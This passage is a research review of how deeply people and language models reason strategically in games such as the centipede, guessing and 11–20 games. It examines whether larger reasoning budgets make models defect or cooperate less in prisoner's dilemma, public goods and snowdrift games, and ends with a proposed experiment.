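### What chess players do

Chess players are good subjects for the centipede game because they have a lot of practice at thinking several moves ahead. By backward induction, the first player should take the larger share of the pot at once. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found in *Field centipedes* that 69% of highly ranked chess players did so, as did every Grandmaster. In earlier experiments by McKelvey and Palfrey, only about 6% of people did.

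Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011), in *Checkmate*, found almost the opposite. Their world-class chess players behaved like students and virtually never took on the first move. The same players also played "Race to 100" games. In one version, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 89 is sure to win, because the opponent can then reach only 90 to 99. The same reasoning, worked backwards, applies to 78, 67 and so on down to 1, so the first player should start with 1.

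Many of the chess players reasoned backwards correctly in these games, but how well they did had no systematic relation to their choices in the centipede game. Levitt and colleagues conclude that the centipede game is a poor test of backward induction. This is because taking at once is best only if the other player is likely to take at the next turn, whereas the winning move in Race to 100 is the same whatever the opponent is thinking.

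The two groups of chess players may have behaved so differently because they had different expectations about each other, but their choices alone can't confirm this. The clearest evidence that expectations matter comes from a laboratory experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij. Students' games ended as backward induction predicts ten times as often when they played against chess players instead of other students. Facing a chess player presumably didn't make the students much better at reasoning, but it gave them good reason to expect that their opponent would punish a pass.

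### How far up the levels the evidence goes

Gill and Rosokha didn't look for anyone above level 2, because they thought students were unlikely to reason further about ten complex plans. The study therefore compares only two levels, and about a third of the students fitted neither.

In games with a known end, players may learn to defect earlier without reasoning more deeply. If level 0 follows Grim, a level-k player in an eight-round game first defects in round 9 − k. In the eight-round games that Embrey and colleagues ran, cooperation dropped after about six rounds in the first five games and after four or five rounds in the last five. Under the level-k model, this would be a rise from level 2 to level 3 or 4. But these players had watched many partners defect near the end, and they may only have updated their expectations, like the learners in Ho and Su's model.

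The human evidence on indefinitely repeated games covers little more than the step from level 1 to level 2 reasoning. That step reduces cooperation when the reward for cooperating is low and changes it little when the reward is high. Greater general ability raises cooperation when cooperating is worthwhile and people have to carry out their own plans. Neither finding shows what a third or fourth step of reasoning would do, so we can't tell from the human data whether cooperation eventually rises again.

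## How can the depth of an AI agent's strategic reasoning be measured and varied?

Few people reason beyond two or three steps, so experiments with people reveal little about deeper reasoning. Language models are easier to study because a researcher can tell a model how far its opponent reasons, let it think for longer, or run the same game hundreds of times with one setting changed. But each of these settings also changes things other than depth, and researchers still have to infer a model's depth from its moves and its written reasoning.

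### Settings that change depth, and what else they change

| Setting | What the researcher does | What else it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Required steps | Tells the model to reason in a set number of steps, or just "step by step" | The length of the answer and the topics it covers |
| Reasoning mode | Switches a long chain of reasoning on or off, or compares a reasoning model with an ordinary one | Room to check arithmetic and, if the models differ, their whole training |
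| Effort | Raises or lowers the amount of reasoning before the answer | Cost, and the chance to revise a first answer |
| Explicit recursion | Tells the model to work out what the opponent expects, or states the opponent's level | The model gets the method, and sometimes the depth, ready-made |
| Model size | Runs larger and smaller models from one family | Knowledge of published games, arithmetic, and grasp of the rules |

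Only explicit recursion targets levels directly. With the other settings, a model may reason further about its opponent, or it may just write more about its own payoffs, as in Li and Shirado's five-step trial. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), an instruction to reason step by step lowered one model's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points, but this doesn't show that the model reasoned any further about the other player.

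Comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary ones can also mix the effect of reasoning with other differences between the models. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) compared three reasoning models with three ordinary ones from the same three companies. In one pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet in thinking mode, the reasoning model was also newer. Switching thinking mode on and off within one model avoids this problem. Even then, researchers who use a model over the internet can't be sure that a setting takes effect. Zhang and Sarkar capped each reply at 8,192 tokens but note that the companies running the models may ignore or alter such limits.

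### Why ordinary games hide the higher levels

A game with two actions can separate at most two levels, but having more actions doesn't always help. Zhang and Sarkar give the example of a negotiation game that other researchers had adapted to test language models. Two players each claim part of a pool of items, and both get what they claimed if the claims are compatible. Suppose the pool is ten apples and a level-0 player claims three. A level-1 player makes the best reply, which is to claim the other seven. A level-2 player expects a claim of seven and so claims three, like the level-0 player.

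Zhang and Sarkar therefore built four games in which each level, up to 9 or 10, leads to a different move.

| Game | Rules | Moves from level 0 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Two players each ask for 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 for asking exactly two less than the other or 8 for asking exactly one less | 70, 68, 66 and so on to 50 |
| All-pay auction | Two players each bid 0 to 10 for a prize of 12, and both pay their bids; a tie splits the prize | 0, 1, 2 and so on to 10 |
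| Nash demand | Two players each demand 1 to 20 from a prize of 20; if the demands exceed 20 in total, the lower one earns 80% of its amount and the higher one nothing | 20, 19, 18 and so on to 11, then 9 |
| Ring 11–20 | Five players in a ring each ask for 1 to 20 and receive it, plus 10 for asking exactly three less than the left neighbour or 3 for asking exactly seven more than the right neighbour | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

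In the modified 11–20 game, the best reply is to ask for two less than the other player instead of one less, so a model that only repeats the published answer gets it wrong.

The ring game guards against another shortcut. In the other three games, each level adds or subtracts the same amount, so a model could calculate the level-7 move directly. In the ring, the move also falls by three per level at first, from 20 to 11. But a player who expects both neighbours to ask for 11 would earn 18 by asking for 8, 20 by asking for 20, and 21 by asking for 18, so the level-4 move is 18. A model that kept subtracting three would ask for 8, which doesn't match any level. The sequence returns to 20 at level 10, so this game separates levels only up to 9.

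### Four models at up to ten steps

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In the recursive condition, they told the model its opponent's level, from 0 to 9, and the correct move was one level higher. In the inductive condition, they withheld the level but let the model look up 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random variation. The table gives the percentage of correct moves in each condition, recursive first. The inductive figures are for opponents with the least random variation.

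| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

In the recursive condition, three of the models were right in 71% to 93% of games, at depths of reasoning that people rarely reach. But the task is easier than free play in one way, because a model that knows its opponent's level doesn't have to decide how deeply to reason.

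Once the correct depth was above 4, Sonnet usually played one level too low, making the move its opponent would make instead of the best reply to that move. The individual steps in its written reasoning were mostly correct, but it took the wrong number of them. The wording may have caused these errors. Zhang and Sarkar described opponents at levels 0 to 3 in ordinary language and gave the level as a number from 4 up, and Sonnet's errors began at that change. They acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of depth.

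In the recursive condition, the depth in a model's written reasoning almost always matched the depth of its move. Zhang and Sarkar could check this only where both depths were clear, so the true rate of agreement is probably somewhat lower.

The scoring may explain much of the apparent collapse in the inductive scores in two of the games. A move counts as correct only if it is the best reply to the opponent's most likely move, but the record also contains less likely moves. In the Nash demand game, the formula that generates the record makes a level-1 opponent demand 19 about 41% of the time, 18 about 24% and 17 about 14%. The "correct" reply is 18, which earns 5.9 on average against this opponent, while a demand of 15 earns 10.5.

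In the all-pay auction, the most profitable bid against a level-1 opponent is 3, but the score counts only 2 as correct. That would explain why 78% to 90% of the models' bids were within one level of the answer while few matched it exactly. In the modified 11–20 game at depth 10, the score counts 50 as correct, but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 games. Asking for 50 earns about 68 on average against the noisy opponent in that game, so 70 was the better choice. A model that read the record well and chose the most profitable move could therefore get a very low score.

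Zhang and Sarkar also checked whether the models' written reasoning in the inductive condition mentioned what the opponent expected the model to do. DeepSeek was right in 21% of the games where its reasoning mentioned this and 10% of the games where it didn't, and the other models showed gaps in the same direction. But Sonnet mentioned the opponent's expectations least often, in 6% of games, and was slightly more accurate overall than the other models. Models may therefore mention these expectations more often in games that are easier to score well in.

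### One model, several estimates

Most estimates of models' depth come from games that don't separate the levels so cleanly. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 models on 13 games, running each game 30 times. They estimated an average number of reasoning steps, τ, as in the cognitive hierarchy, but allowed players to make errors and assumed that those who reason more deeply make fewer. The table gives the estimates for three reasoning models and one ordinary model, GPT-4o, in the basic version of each game. In a sequential game one player moves first, and in a signalling game one player sends a signal that the other has to interpret.

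| Model | Competitive | Stag hunt type | Mixed-motive | Sequential | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 2.85 | 3.98 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 0.64 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 0.52 | 3.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.22 | 3.59 |

o1's estimated depth is almost five steps in one game and almost zero in the mixed-motive game, for which Jia and colleagues give the prisoner's dilemma as an example. Every level from 1 up defects in a prisoner's dilemma, so τ there mostly reflects how often a model defected. A model that deliberately cooperated would get an estimate near 0, and so would one that chose at random. The low estimate therefore probably doesn't mean that o1 couldn't reason about the game. This is a serious flaw for a study of cooperation, because τ can't be used to tell shallow reasoning from a low rate of defection.

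Jia and colleagues also told the models that didn't already reason at length to reason step by step. Claude 3 Opus's estimated reasoning depth rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in the competitive game but fell from 3.39 to 0.27 in the stag-hunt-type game. The instruction tended to raise estimates that were initially low and had no consistent effect elsewhere.

Kader and Lee used games with more possible moves and collected 100 responses from each model. Besides the 11–20 game, they used the guessing game with multipliers of one-half, two-thirds and four-thirds, and a two-player guessing game in which the players can have different multipliers and ranges. Their estimates of τ also vary widely from game to game:

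| Player | Guessing game, 2/3 of average | Guessing game, 4/3 of average | Two-player guessing | 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

The reasoning models seem to reason more deeply than people in the first column and less deeply in the last. Some of these figures are uncertain. For example, the estimate of 0 for people has a margin of error that extends to 1.09, and it comes from Nagel's data, in which almost half of the first guesses were close to what one or two steps of reasoning would produce.

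A high estimate of reasoning depth doesn't always reflect reasoning about an opponent. Kader and Lee's highest figure for o1, 7.09, comes from a two-player guessing game with the usual multiplier of two-thirds. The lower number always wins in that game, so a player can safely choose 0 without thinking about the other player.

### What a model can do and what it chooses to do

A model may also play at a low level because it expects a shallow opponent. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, separate three things that a single move combines:

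- the belief, which is what the model expects its opponent to do
- the evaluation, which is how it works out what each reply would earn
- the choice it finally makes

To test evaluation and choice, they told each model the opponent's level and checked whether its move was the best reply. To study beliefs, they let the models decide how far to reason and varied the description of the opponent. Throughout, they compared the models' moves with their written reasoning. They used the guessing game, the 11–20 game and a new game that the models couldn't have seen in training, presented as a payoff table with no story.

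Most of the models could follow a stated belief through many levels, and their mistakes in the guessing game were mostly arithmetic. When they could choose how many levels to reason through, most stopped at level 3 or 4. Their choice depended heavily on the opponent. OpenAI's o3 usually played at level 2 against a human but guessed 0, the equilibrium, against an expert. Its level-2 guess therefore reflects how it expects a human to play rather than the limit of its reasoning, much like the choices of Alaoui and Penta's students.

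A researcher who treats equilibrium play as the best play will misread such results. If the average guess in a group of people is 37, the winning number is about 25. A level-2 guess of 22 comes close, while the equilibrium guess of 0 misses by 25. Teo cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which advanced models guessed about 18 where people guessed about 37, which is too low to do well against those people. In the 11–20 game, some models' explanations referred to the equilibrium, which requires players to randomise, but the models then requested the same one or two numbers repeatedly. An opponent who noticed this could undercut them.

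The amount a model writes is no better a measure of depth. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that the number of tokens didn't predict how accurately a model replied to an opponent whose level it knew. In free play, o3-mini wrote out 3.1 steps on average, yet its most common guess was at level 9. Claude 3.7, without its thinking mode, wrote out 5.6 steps on average and most often guessed at level 4. A model can write a few steps and then jump to an answer near the equilibrium, or it can continue past its final guess and then return to it, as o3 did in 21% of its runs. A larger reasoning budget may therefore produce more checking or revision without adding a level.

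### Larger models from the same family

To isolate the effect of size, Teo used only models from the Qwen 2.5 family. He tested six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, each with and without training to follow instructions. He combined these with five settings for randomness, two levels of numerical precision and three ways of presenting the game, which makes 360 combinations.

In the guessing game, larger models generally made lower guesses, which counts as deeper reasoning, but two of the six sizes did not fit this pattern. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 at the lower precision, close to the equilibrium, and about 44.5 at the higher precision. Teo treats the low guess as a side effect of compressing the model to lower precision. Someone who tested only the compressed version might have concluded that the model reasoned very deeply.

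The largest model guessed 44.44 at every randomness setting. That is less than one step down from 50, but two steps down from 100, the highest possible guess, because 100 × (2/3)² = 44.44. Nobody can guess above 100, so the winning number can't exceed 66.7, and a player who expects everyone to realise this won't guess above 44.4. Whether the largest model fits Teo's trend therefore depends on whether its steps are counted from 50 or from 100.

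Teo's second measure of depth is how much a model's contribution in a public goods game rises when it is told that the others contributed more on average. For each extra token the others gave, the 1.5-billion-parameter model added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model added 0.47 to 0.70. The larger model's range is close to that of people who match others' giving. Model size clearly affects this measure, but the measure isn't a level of reasoning in the usual sense. A player who cares only about money gives nothing whatever the others give, so matching them reflects a preference or a habit.

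In the human experiment that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round over ten rounds. The average contribution rose slightly for models of every size. The largest instruction-trained model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a known end. But when Teo announced the last round, the model kept contributing its usual amount in all but one case, which he dismisses as noise.

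Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed level associated with a type of game and don't work backwards from the game's end. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit a model that could work backwards but gave anyway. They also don't show what stronger models would do. Teo cites a 25-model benchmark by Affonso in which capable models defected in the last round.

### Remembering a famous game

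Language models' training data probably includes the classic experiments, so the models may reproduce the usual answer without working it out. One way to check is to change the numbers. When Kader and Lee changed the guessing game's target from two-thirds of the average to four-thirds, each step of reasoning raised the guess towards 100 instead of lowering it towards 0. The estimated depth of reasoning fell from 4.42 to 0.95 for o1, and to 0 for the other five models. Kader and Lee suggest that the training data mostly contained versions in which the guesses go down. But the estimate for people was also only 0.36, so the upward version may simply be harder. With feedback over ten rounds, all but one of the models got close to 100.

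Bin Tareaf tested twelve openly available models more systematically. One variant of each game kept the payoffs but changed the story and the names of the actions. Another changed the payoffs so that the well-known result was no longer the profitable one. In the 11–20 game, for example, the bonus went to whoever asked for more than the other player, instead of less.

The clearest evidence of recall comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often refuse offers below about a third. In the altered version, a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points, so refusing any lower offer earned more than accepting it. Only one model, a small one trained to reason, refused offers up to 37 and accepted those of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30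 but lost points by accepting 33 and 37, so its cut-off was close to the human one. Whether a model could name the experiment didn't predict how it would behave. Bin Tareaf acknowledges that the evidence for a benefit from reasoning training comes from a single model.

The main 11–20 result is that, in the standard game, larger Qwen3 models made requests closer to those of Arad and Rubinstein's students. On a scale where 1 is the full width of the range, the distance fell from 0.637 for the 4-billion-parameter model to 0.576, 0.218 and then 0.062 for the 32-billion-parameter one. This distance measures similarity to the students, who mostly asked for 17 to 19, though Bin Tareaf describes the trend as strategic depth improving with size. A distance of 0.637 is possible only if the smallest model mostly asked for numbers at or near 11. The usual method counts levels down from 20, which makes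 a request of 11 level 9, so it would rank the smallest model as the deepest reasoner.

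## Does a larger reasoning budget make a language model defect in a single encounter?

In a prisoner's dilemma or public goods game played once, theory predicts that cooperation drops when a player starts to best-respond and that further steps of reasoning have no effect. Li and Shirado come closest to testing this on language models. They first had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a four-player public goods game, in which a player who contributes 100 points loses 50 overall and each of the others gains 50.

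### From one reasoning step to fifteen

Li and Shirado required GPT-4o to list a fixed number of reasoning steps before stating its choice. If the list had the wrong length, they asked again until it was right. They ran 100 trials in each condition.

With a single step, which the study counts as no reasoning, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials. With five or six steps, the rate fell by roughly 60%, to about 38% if that figure is relative or 36% if it means percentage points. With 15 steps, the rate was 33%. The further drop of three to five points is well within chance for samples of this size, so nearly all of the decline had already appeared with five or six steps.

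In another condition, GPT-4o saw its answer again and could revise it. This reflection reduced cooperation by 57.7%. That figure must be a relative decrease, because two sets of 100 trials can differ only by a whole number of percentage points. About 41% of the final answers were therefore cooperative.

The five-step trial described earlier suggests why the fall in cooperation came so early. The model didn't compare contributing with keeping its points until the fourth step, and a shorter list of steps may end before that comparison. Steps after it add little, because keeping the points earns more whatever the others do.

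But keeping the points is the better choice only if the model aims to earn as much as possible for itself. The prompt explained how players earn points but never told the model to maximise its own. In the sample trial, the model supplied that aim itself, naming self-interest in its last step as the thing to maximise. If it had aimed for the highest group total, the same arithmetic would have favoured contributing, which adds 100 points to the total each time. Longer answers may therefore reduce cooperation because the model introduces a selfish goal in them, even if it reasons no more deeply about the other players.

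Each model made one choice, but the prompt described future interaction as uncertain, so the game was also not quite a single encounter. Li and Shirado worded it this way to avoid the defection that people show in a last round. The wording may give even a selfish player a reason to contribute. Suppose all four players follow Grim. Contributing earns each of them 200 points a round, while a player who keeps the points earns 250 once and 100 in every later round. Contributing is the better plan if the chance of another round is more than one in three. This might explain some of the cooperation that remained after 15 steps, but concern for the other players would explain it equally well.

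GPT-4o's cooperation fell by about 60 points, which Li and Shirado compare to the human pattern of "spontaneous giving and calculated greed". The resemblance is weaker than the comparison suggests, because the best-known gap in cooperation between people made to decide quickly and people made to wait was about 15 points and may not be real.

### Switching reasoning on in five model families

In their second experiment, Li and Shirado compared models with and without built-in reasoning, again over 100 trials per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who received double. They also included the dictator game, in which the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has no say. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it.

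| Models compared | Average gift in the dictator game (points) | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 49.6 / 42.0 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47.3 / 29.7 | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 48.8 / 27.6 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 41.0 / 32.1 | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |
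| Qwen3-30B, thinking off / on | 50.0 / 9.9 | 100% / 0% | 64% / 0% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every comparison, but the size of the difference varies widely. Only the Claude and Qwen rows compare a model with itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude had one of the smallest drops, still cooperating in 96% of trials with up to 6,144 tokens of thinking, while Qwen had the largest and stopped cooperating entirely. DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected even without built-in reasoning. In the other three rows, the two models may also differ in their training, although Li and Shirado assume that models released within months of each other share most of it.

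In the dictator game, no player has to anticipate what another will do. Giving still fell with reasoning in all five model families, so at least part of reasoning's effect on these models is unrelated to predicting another player.

Anticipation also matters little in the other two games. In this prisoner's dilemma, giving costs 100 points and earns the partner 200, whatever the partner does, so a player who values the partner's points at w times her own gives if w is above one-half. In the public goods game, the threshold is one-third. Neither rule depends on her expectations, so this kind of concern for others can't produce swings in these games.

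A fall in w doesn't explain everything. In the dictator game, where each point given away became one point for the partner, o1 still gave 42 points on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each point given became two, it gave in only 16% of trials. A player who simply valued the partner's points would be more willing to give in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who wanted equal outcomes would split the points in the dictator game, but would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma only if she expected her partner to. o1 may reason more like this second player, in which case its expectations do matter, but its choices alone can't establish that.

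### Less cooperative, but not always more selfish

If reasoning simply made models selfish, they should also stop giving up points to punish others. Li and Shirado tested this with three more games. In the ultimatum game, the model stated the smallest share of 100 points it would accept. In the second game, the model had given a partner 50 points and received nothing back, and it could give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. In the third, it could do the same to a player who had taken points from somebody else.

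| Models compared (without / with reasoning) | Lowest acceptable offer (points) | Punished a partner who gave nothing | Punished a player who took from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 10.0 / 6.8 | 13% / 4% | 98% / 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 9.2 / 7.6 | 100% / 74% | 100% / 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 10.0 / 21.9 | 90% / 79% | 95% / 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 20.1 / 22.1 | 92% / 74% | 97% / 100% |
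| Qwen3-30B, thinking off / on | 27.5 / 21.2 | 96% / 57% | 100% / 59% |

Reasoning reduced punishment of the ungenerous partner in all five families. In the other two games, it made the DeepSeek and Claude models stricter, sometimes only slightly, and the rest more lenient. The oddest case is DeepSeek-R1, which never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, yet paid in every trial to punish someone who had done it no harm. A purely selfish player in a single encounter would neither cooperate nor punish. Li and Shirado claim a consistent reduction in norm enforcement in their abstract, which is too strong for these results, but they are more careful in the body of the paper.

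### Ten rounds in mixed groups

A model that defects might still be choosing well if defecting earns it more points. To test this, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four that played the public goods game for ten rounds. The agents received 100 new points in each round and saw everyone's earlier choices and earnings. Li and Shirado ran 100 games with each of the five possible mixes of the two models, from all GPT-4o to all o1.

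Groups made up only of GPT-4o agents averaged a total of 3,932 points, while groups made up only of o1 agents averaged 740. These totals seem to count only the points a group gained beyond those it was given, up to a maximum of 4,000. If so, each agent finished a round with an average of about 198 points in the GPT-4o groups and about 119 in the o1 groups.

The all-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time throughout. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o at first, because it kept its own points and took its share of what the others contributed. GPT-4o then contributed less and less, and the decline was steeper in groups with more o1 agents. Cooperation by o1 rose a little in mixed groups, but not enough to offset GPT-4o's decline. With two agents of each kind, the group's cooperation rate started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. Each additional o1 agent lowered the group's total.

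So o1's choices earned it more in a mixed group but left a group made up only of o1 agents worse off. We would expect this in any social dilemma, and it doesn't require o1 to have reasoned about the other agents. An agent with a fixed rule of contributing one time in five would also have earned more than GPT-4o in the early rounds.

### Imposing the levels directly

None of these experiments controlled how many steps a model reasoned about the other player. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) came closer by building levels of reasoning into the procedure. At level 1, the model receives the game and answers. At level 2, a fresh session first predicts what a level-1 opponent would do, and the model chooses after seeing that prediction. At level 3, the predicted opponent is at level 2, and so on. The paper's level 1 involves no anticipation, so it corresponds roughly to level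 0 in standard theory, and each higher level is also numbered one too high.

Step-by-step thinking does seem to add depth. In a guessing game with a target of 0.8 times the average, GPT-4's first guess was 0.25 steps below 50 with a plain prompt and 1.25 steps below when it was told to think step by step. It was 1.18 steps below at level 2 and 1.89 at level 3. Having the model criticise and revise its answer gave only 0.89 steps, even though this used six times as many tokens over the whole game as step-by-step thinking. If GPT-4o behaves similarly, Li and Shirado's longer lists may have added about one step of depth, which is enough for a selfish player to defect in a public goods game.

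Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 play the prisoner's dilemma at levels 1 to 4. The table shows how many times out of ten a player cooperated, with two numbers where two players of the same level behaved differently.

| Player's level | Against level 1 | Against level 2 | Against level 3 | Against level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 and 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
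| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |

Cooperation clearly disappears as the level rises, but the details are unreliable. When two identical level-2 players met, one cooperated twice and the other seven times. A gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

A level-2 player always assumes a level-1 opponent, so in a true single encounter its choice couldn't depend on whom it actually faced. Yet in the level-2 row, it cooperated seven times against level 1 and only once or twice against levels 3 and 4. The procedure also gives the model a record of the opponent's past moves, so the ten games were probably ten rounds against the same opponent, with the level-2 player reacting to earlier defections. The first column is therefore the most useful for a single encounter, because a level-1 opponent always cooperated and gave nobody a reason to retaliate.

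### A drop, a slope or a swing?

In Li and Shirado's experiment, GPT-4o's contribution rate fell as its reasoning budget grew, then levelled off at about a third. Theory predicts a drop and then a plateau in a linear public goods game, but for a selfish player the plateau should be at zero. Each trial gives a single yes or no, so even after reasoning, GPT-4o still contributed in about one trial in three. In those trials, it may have given weight to the group's payoff, acted as if there might be another round, or made a mistake.

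Cooperation falls more gradually in the first column of Zhang and colleagues' table, from 10 games out of ten at level 1 to 7, 1 and 0 at levels 2, 3 and 4. Theory predicts no cooperation from level 2 onwards, because a player who expects cooperation still earns more by defecting. GPT-4 apparently often cooperated when it expected cooperation. If that alone explained the results, a level-3 player would expect cooperation 70% of the time and return it in 70% of those cases, so it would cooperate in about five games out of ten. It cooperated in only one. Perhaps making repeated predictions led the model to treat the situation as a textbook problem, but with ten games per cell, the underlying pattern could also be a sharp drop that looks gradual by chance.

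The results from the five model families can't show how cooperation changes as the reasoning budget grows, because they compare only reasoning on with reasoning off. A sudden drop, a gradual decline and a fluctuation measured at its low point would all look the same.

Cooperation does not recover in either curve, but theory rules out a recovery for a selfish player in both games. One could appear only in a game like snowdrift.

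### Chicken and the stag hunt

Some published studies of language models include snowdrift, chicken or the stag hunt, but none appears to have measured cooperation in these games at several reasoning budgets.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise their points and set reasoning effort to "low" wherever they could, except in one prisoner's dilemma test that ran Google's Gemini at four effort settings. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, eight of nine models defected essentially every time, so a larger reasoning budget could not make those eight noticeably less cooperative. In chicken, most of the five models that played it chose to swerve with a probability of 90%, the game's mixed equilibrium. In the stag hunt, they mostly hunted the stag. Each figure is based on ten samples.

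Repeating this version of chicken at higher reasoning budgets might not reveal swings between swerving and going straight, even if they exist. A driver loses 10 points in a crash and 1 point if only she swerves, so she should go straight only if she is over 90% sure that the other will swerve. Under plain level-k reasoning she can be certain of that, and the actions alternate from one level to the next. In a cognitive hierarchy with an average of 1.5 steps, she believes that at least 22% of drivers are at level 0 and that half of those go straight. She therefore never expects more than 89% to swerve, so she swerves at every level from 1 up.

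*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, each playing against itself, on 1,535 stories about AI risks, such as two states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. On average, both sides cooperated in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and 77% of chicken games, and they reached the best joint outcome in 57% of stag hunts. Individual models' rates of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 2% to 98%, so we would learn very little about depth by comparing a shallow model with a different, deeper one.

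Cobben and colleagues also tried adding messages or binding agreements to the stories to help the players cooperate. In chicken, models told that the other side would swerve often went straight, and the share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with agreements. Going straight because the other player is expected to swerve is the move that swings a player from cooperation to defection in a snowdrift-type game, and the crashes resemble what happens when two players each believe they are one step ahead. But the models were given this expectation, and whether they would form it themselves with more reasoning is still open.

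The nearest evidence from late 2026 comes from a game without conflicting interests. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to coordinate with partners they had never played with. More reasoning effort lowered the scores of two smaller models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, because they more often invented a convention and assumed that their partner shared it. This error in reasoning about others would also be a serious problem in a stag hunt, where a player who wrongly assumes a shared understanding ends up hunting the stag alone.

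### An experiment that could show a swing

A decisive test would need two versions of snowdrift in which, according to theory, more reasoning should shift cooperation in opposite directions. If the payoffs in the earlier examples are multiplied by ten, each player gets 20 when both cooperate and 10 when both defect. A lone defector gets 25 and a lone cooperator 13 in the first game, compared with 23 and 15 in the second. A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt would serve as controls. The table shows what three explanations of a reasoning effect predict for a model that initially chooses roughly at random or cooperates slightly more often than that.

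| Game | Reasoning adds levels | Reasoning leads to equilibrium play | Reasoning only reduces concern for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (25, 5) | Drops once, then stays at 0% | Drops to 0% | Falls |
| Stag hunt (15, 8) | Rises once, then stays at 100% | Could settle on either action | Little change |
| Snowdrift (25, 13) | Defect, cooperate, defect, cooperate | Settles near 37.5% | Falls or stays the same |
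| Mirror snowdrift (23, 15) | Cooperate, defect, cooperate, defect | Settles near 62.5% | Falls or stays the same |

The numbers in brackets are the payoffs to a lone defector and a lone cooperator. The second column assumes plain level-k reasoning. A cognitive hierarchy gives a less regular sequence, but the two snowdrift games still mirror each other. Comparing them therefore helps distinguish added levels of reasoning from a general drift towards selfishness or caution. The drift would move choices in both games the same way, while each added level would move them in opposite directions.

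In the first half of the experiment, the researcher would impose the levels by telling the model that it faces a program of a stated level, as in Zhang and Sarkar's recursive condition, here from 0 to 5. Every level should be defined in similar wording, since a change of wording may have caused some of the errors in that study. The programs should be real, and the model should not believe that it faces a copy of itself, because Kundu and colleagues found that most models become more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma when they are told that the other player reasons very much as they do.

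The second half would leave the opponent's level unstated and vary only the reasoning budget. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", varied the budget by stopping the model's thinking at limits between 64 and 2,048 tokens, with the model and prompt format kept fixed. Switching the thinking mode or effort level also changes the text the model receives. The token-limit method requires an open model. Effort settings on commercial models are a poor substitute, because users can't see how much reasoning they get and, as *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found on four benchmarks, models can fail at higher effort on tasks they solve at lower effort.

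A token limit does not set the level at which a model reasons, so at each limit the model should also play one of Zhang and Sarkar's games in which every level leads to a different move. It should also play a dictator game to measure its generosity. The researcher should count the reasoning steps written out in each snowdrift run and sort the runs by that count as well as by budget. Otherwise, a mixture of level-1 and level-2 runs could average out and hide the difference in cooperation between the levels.

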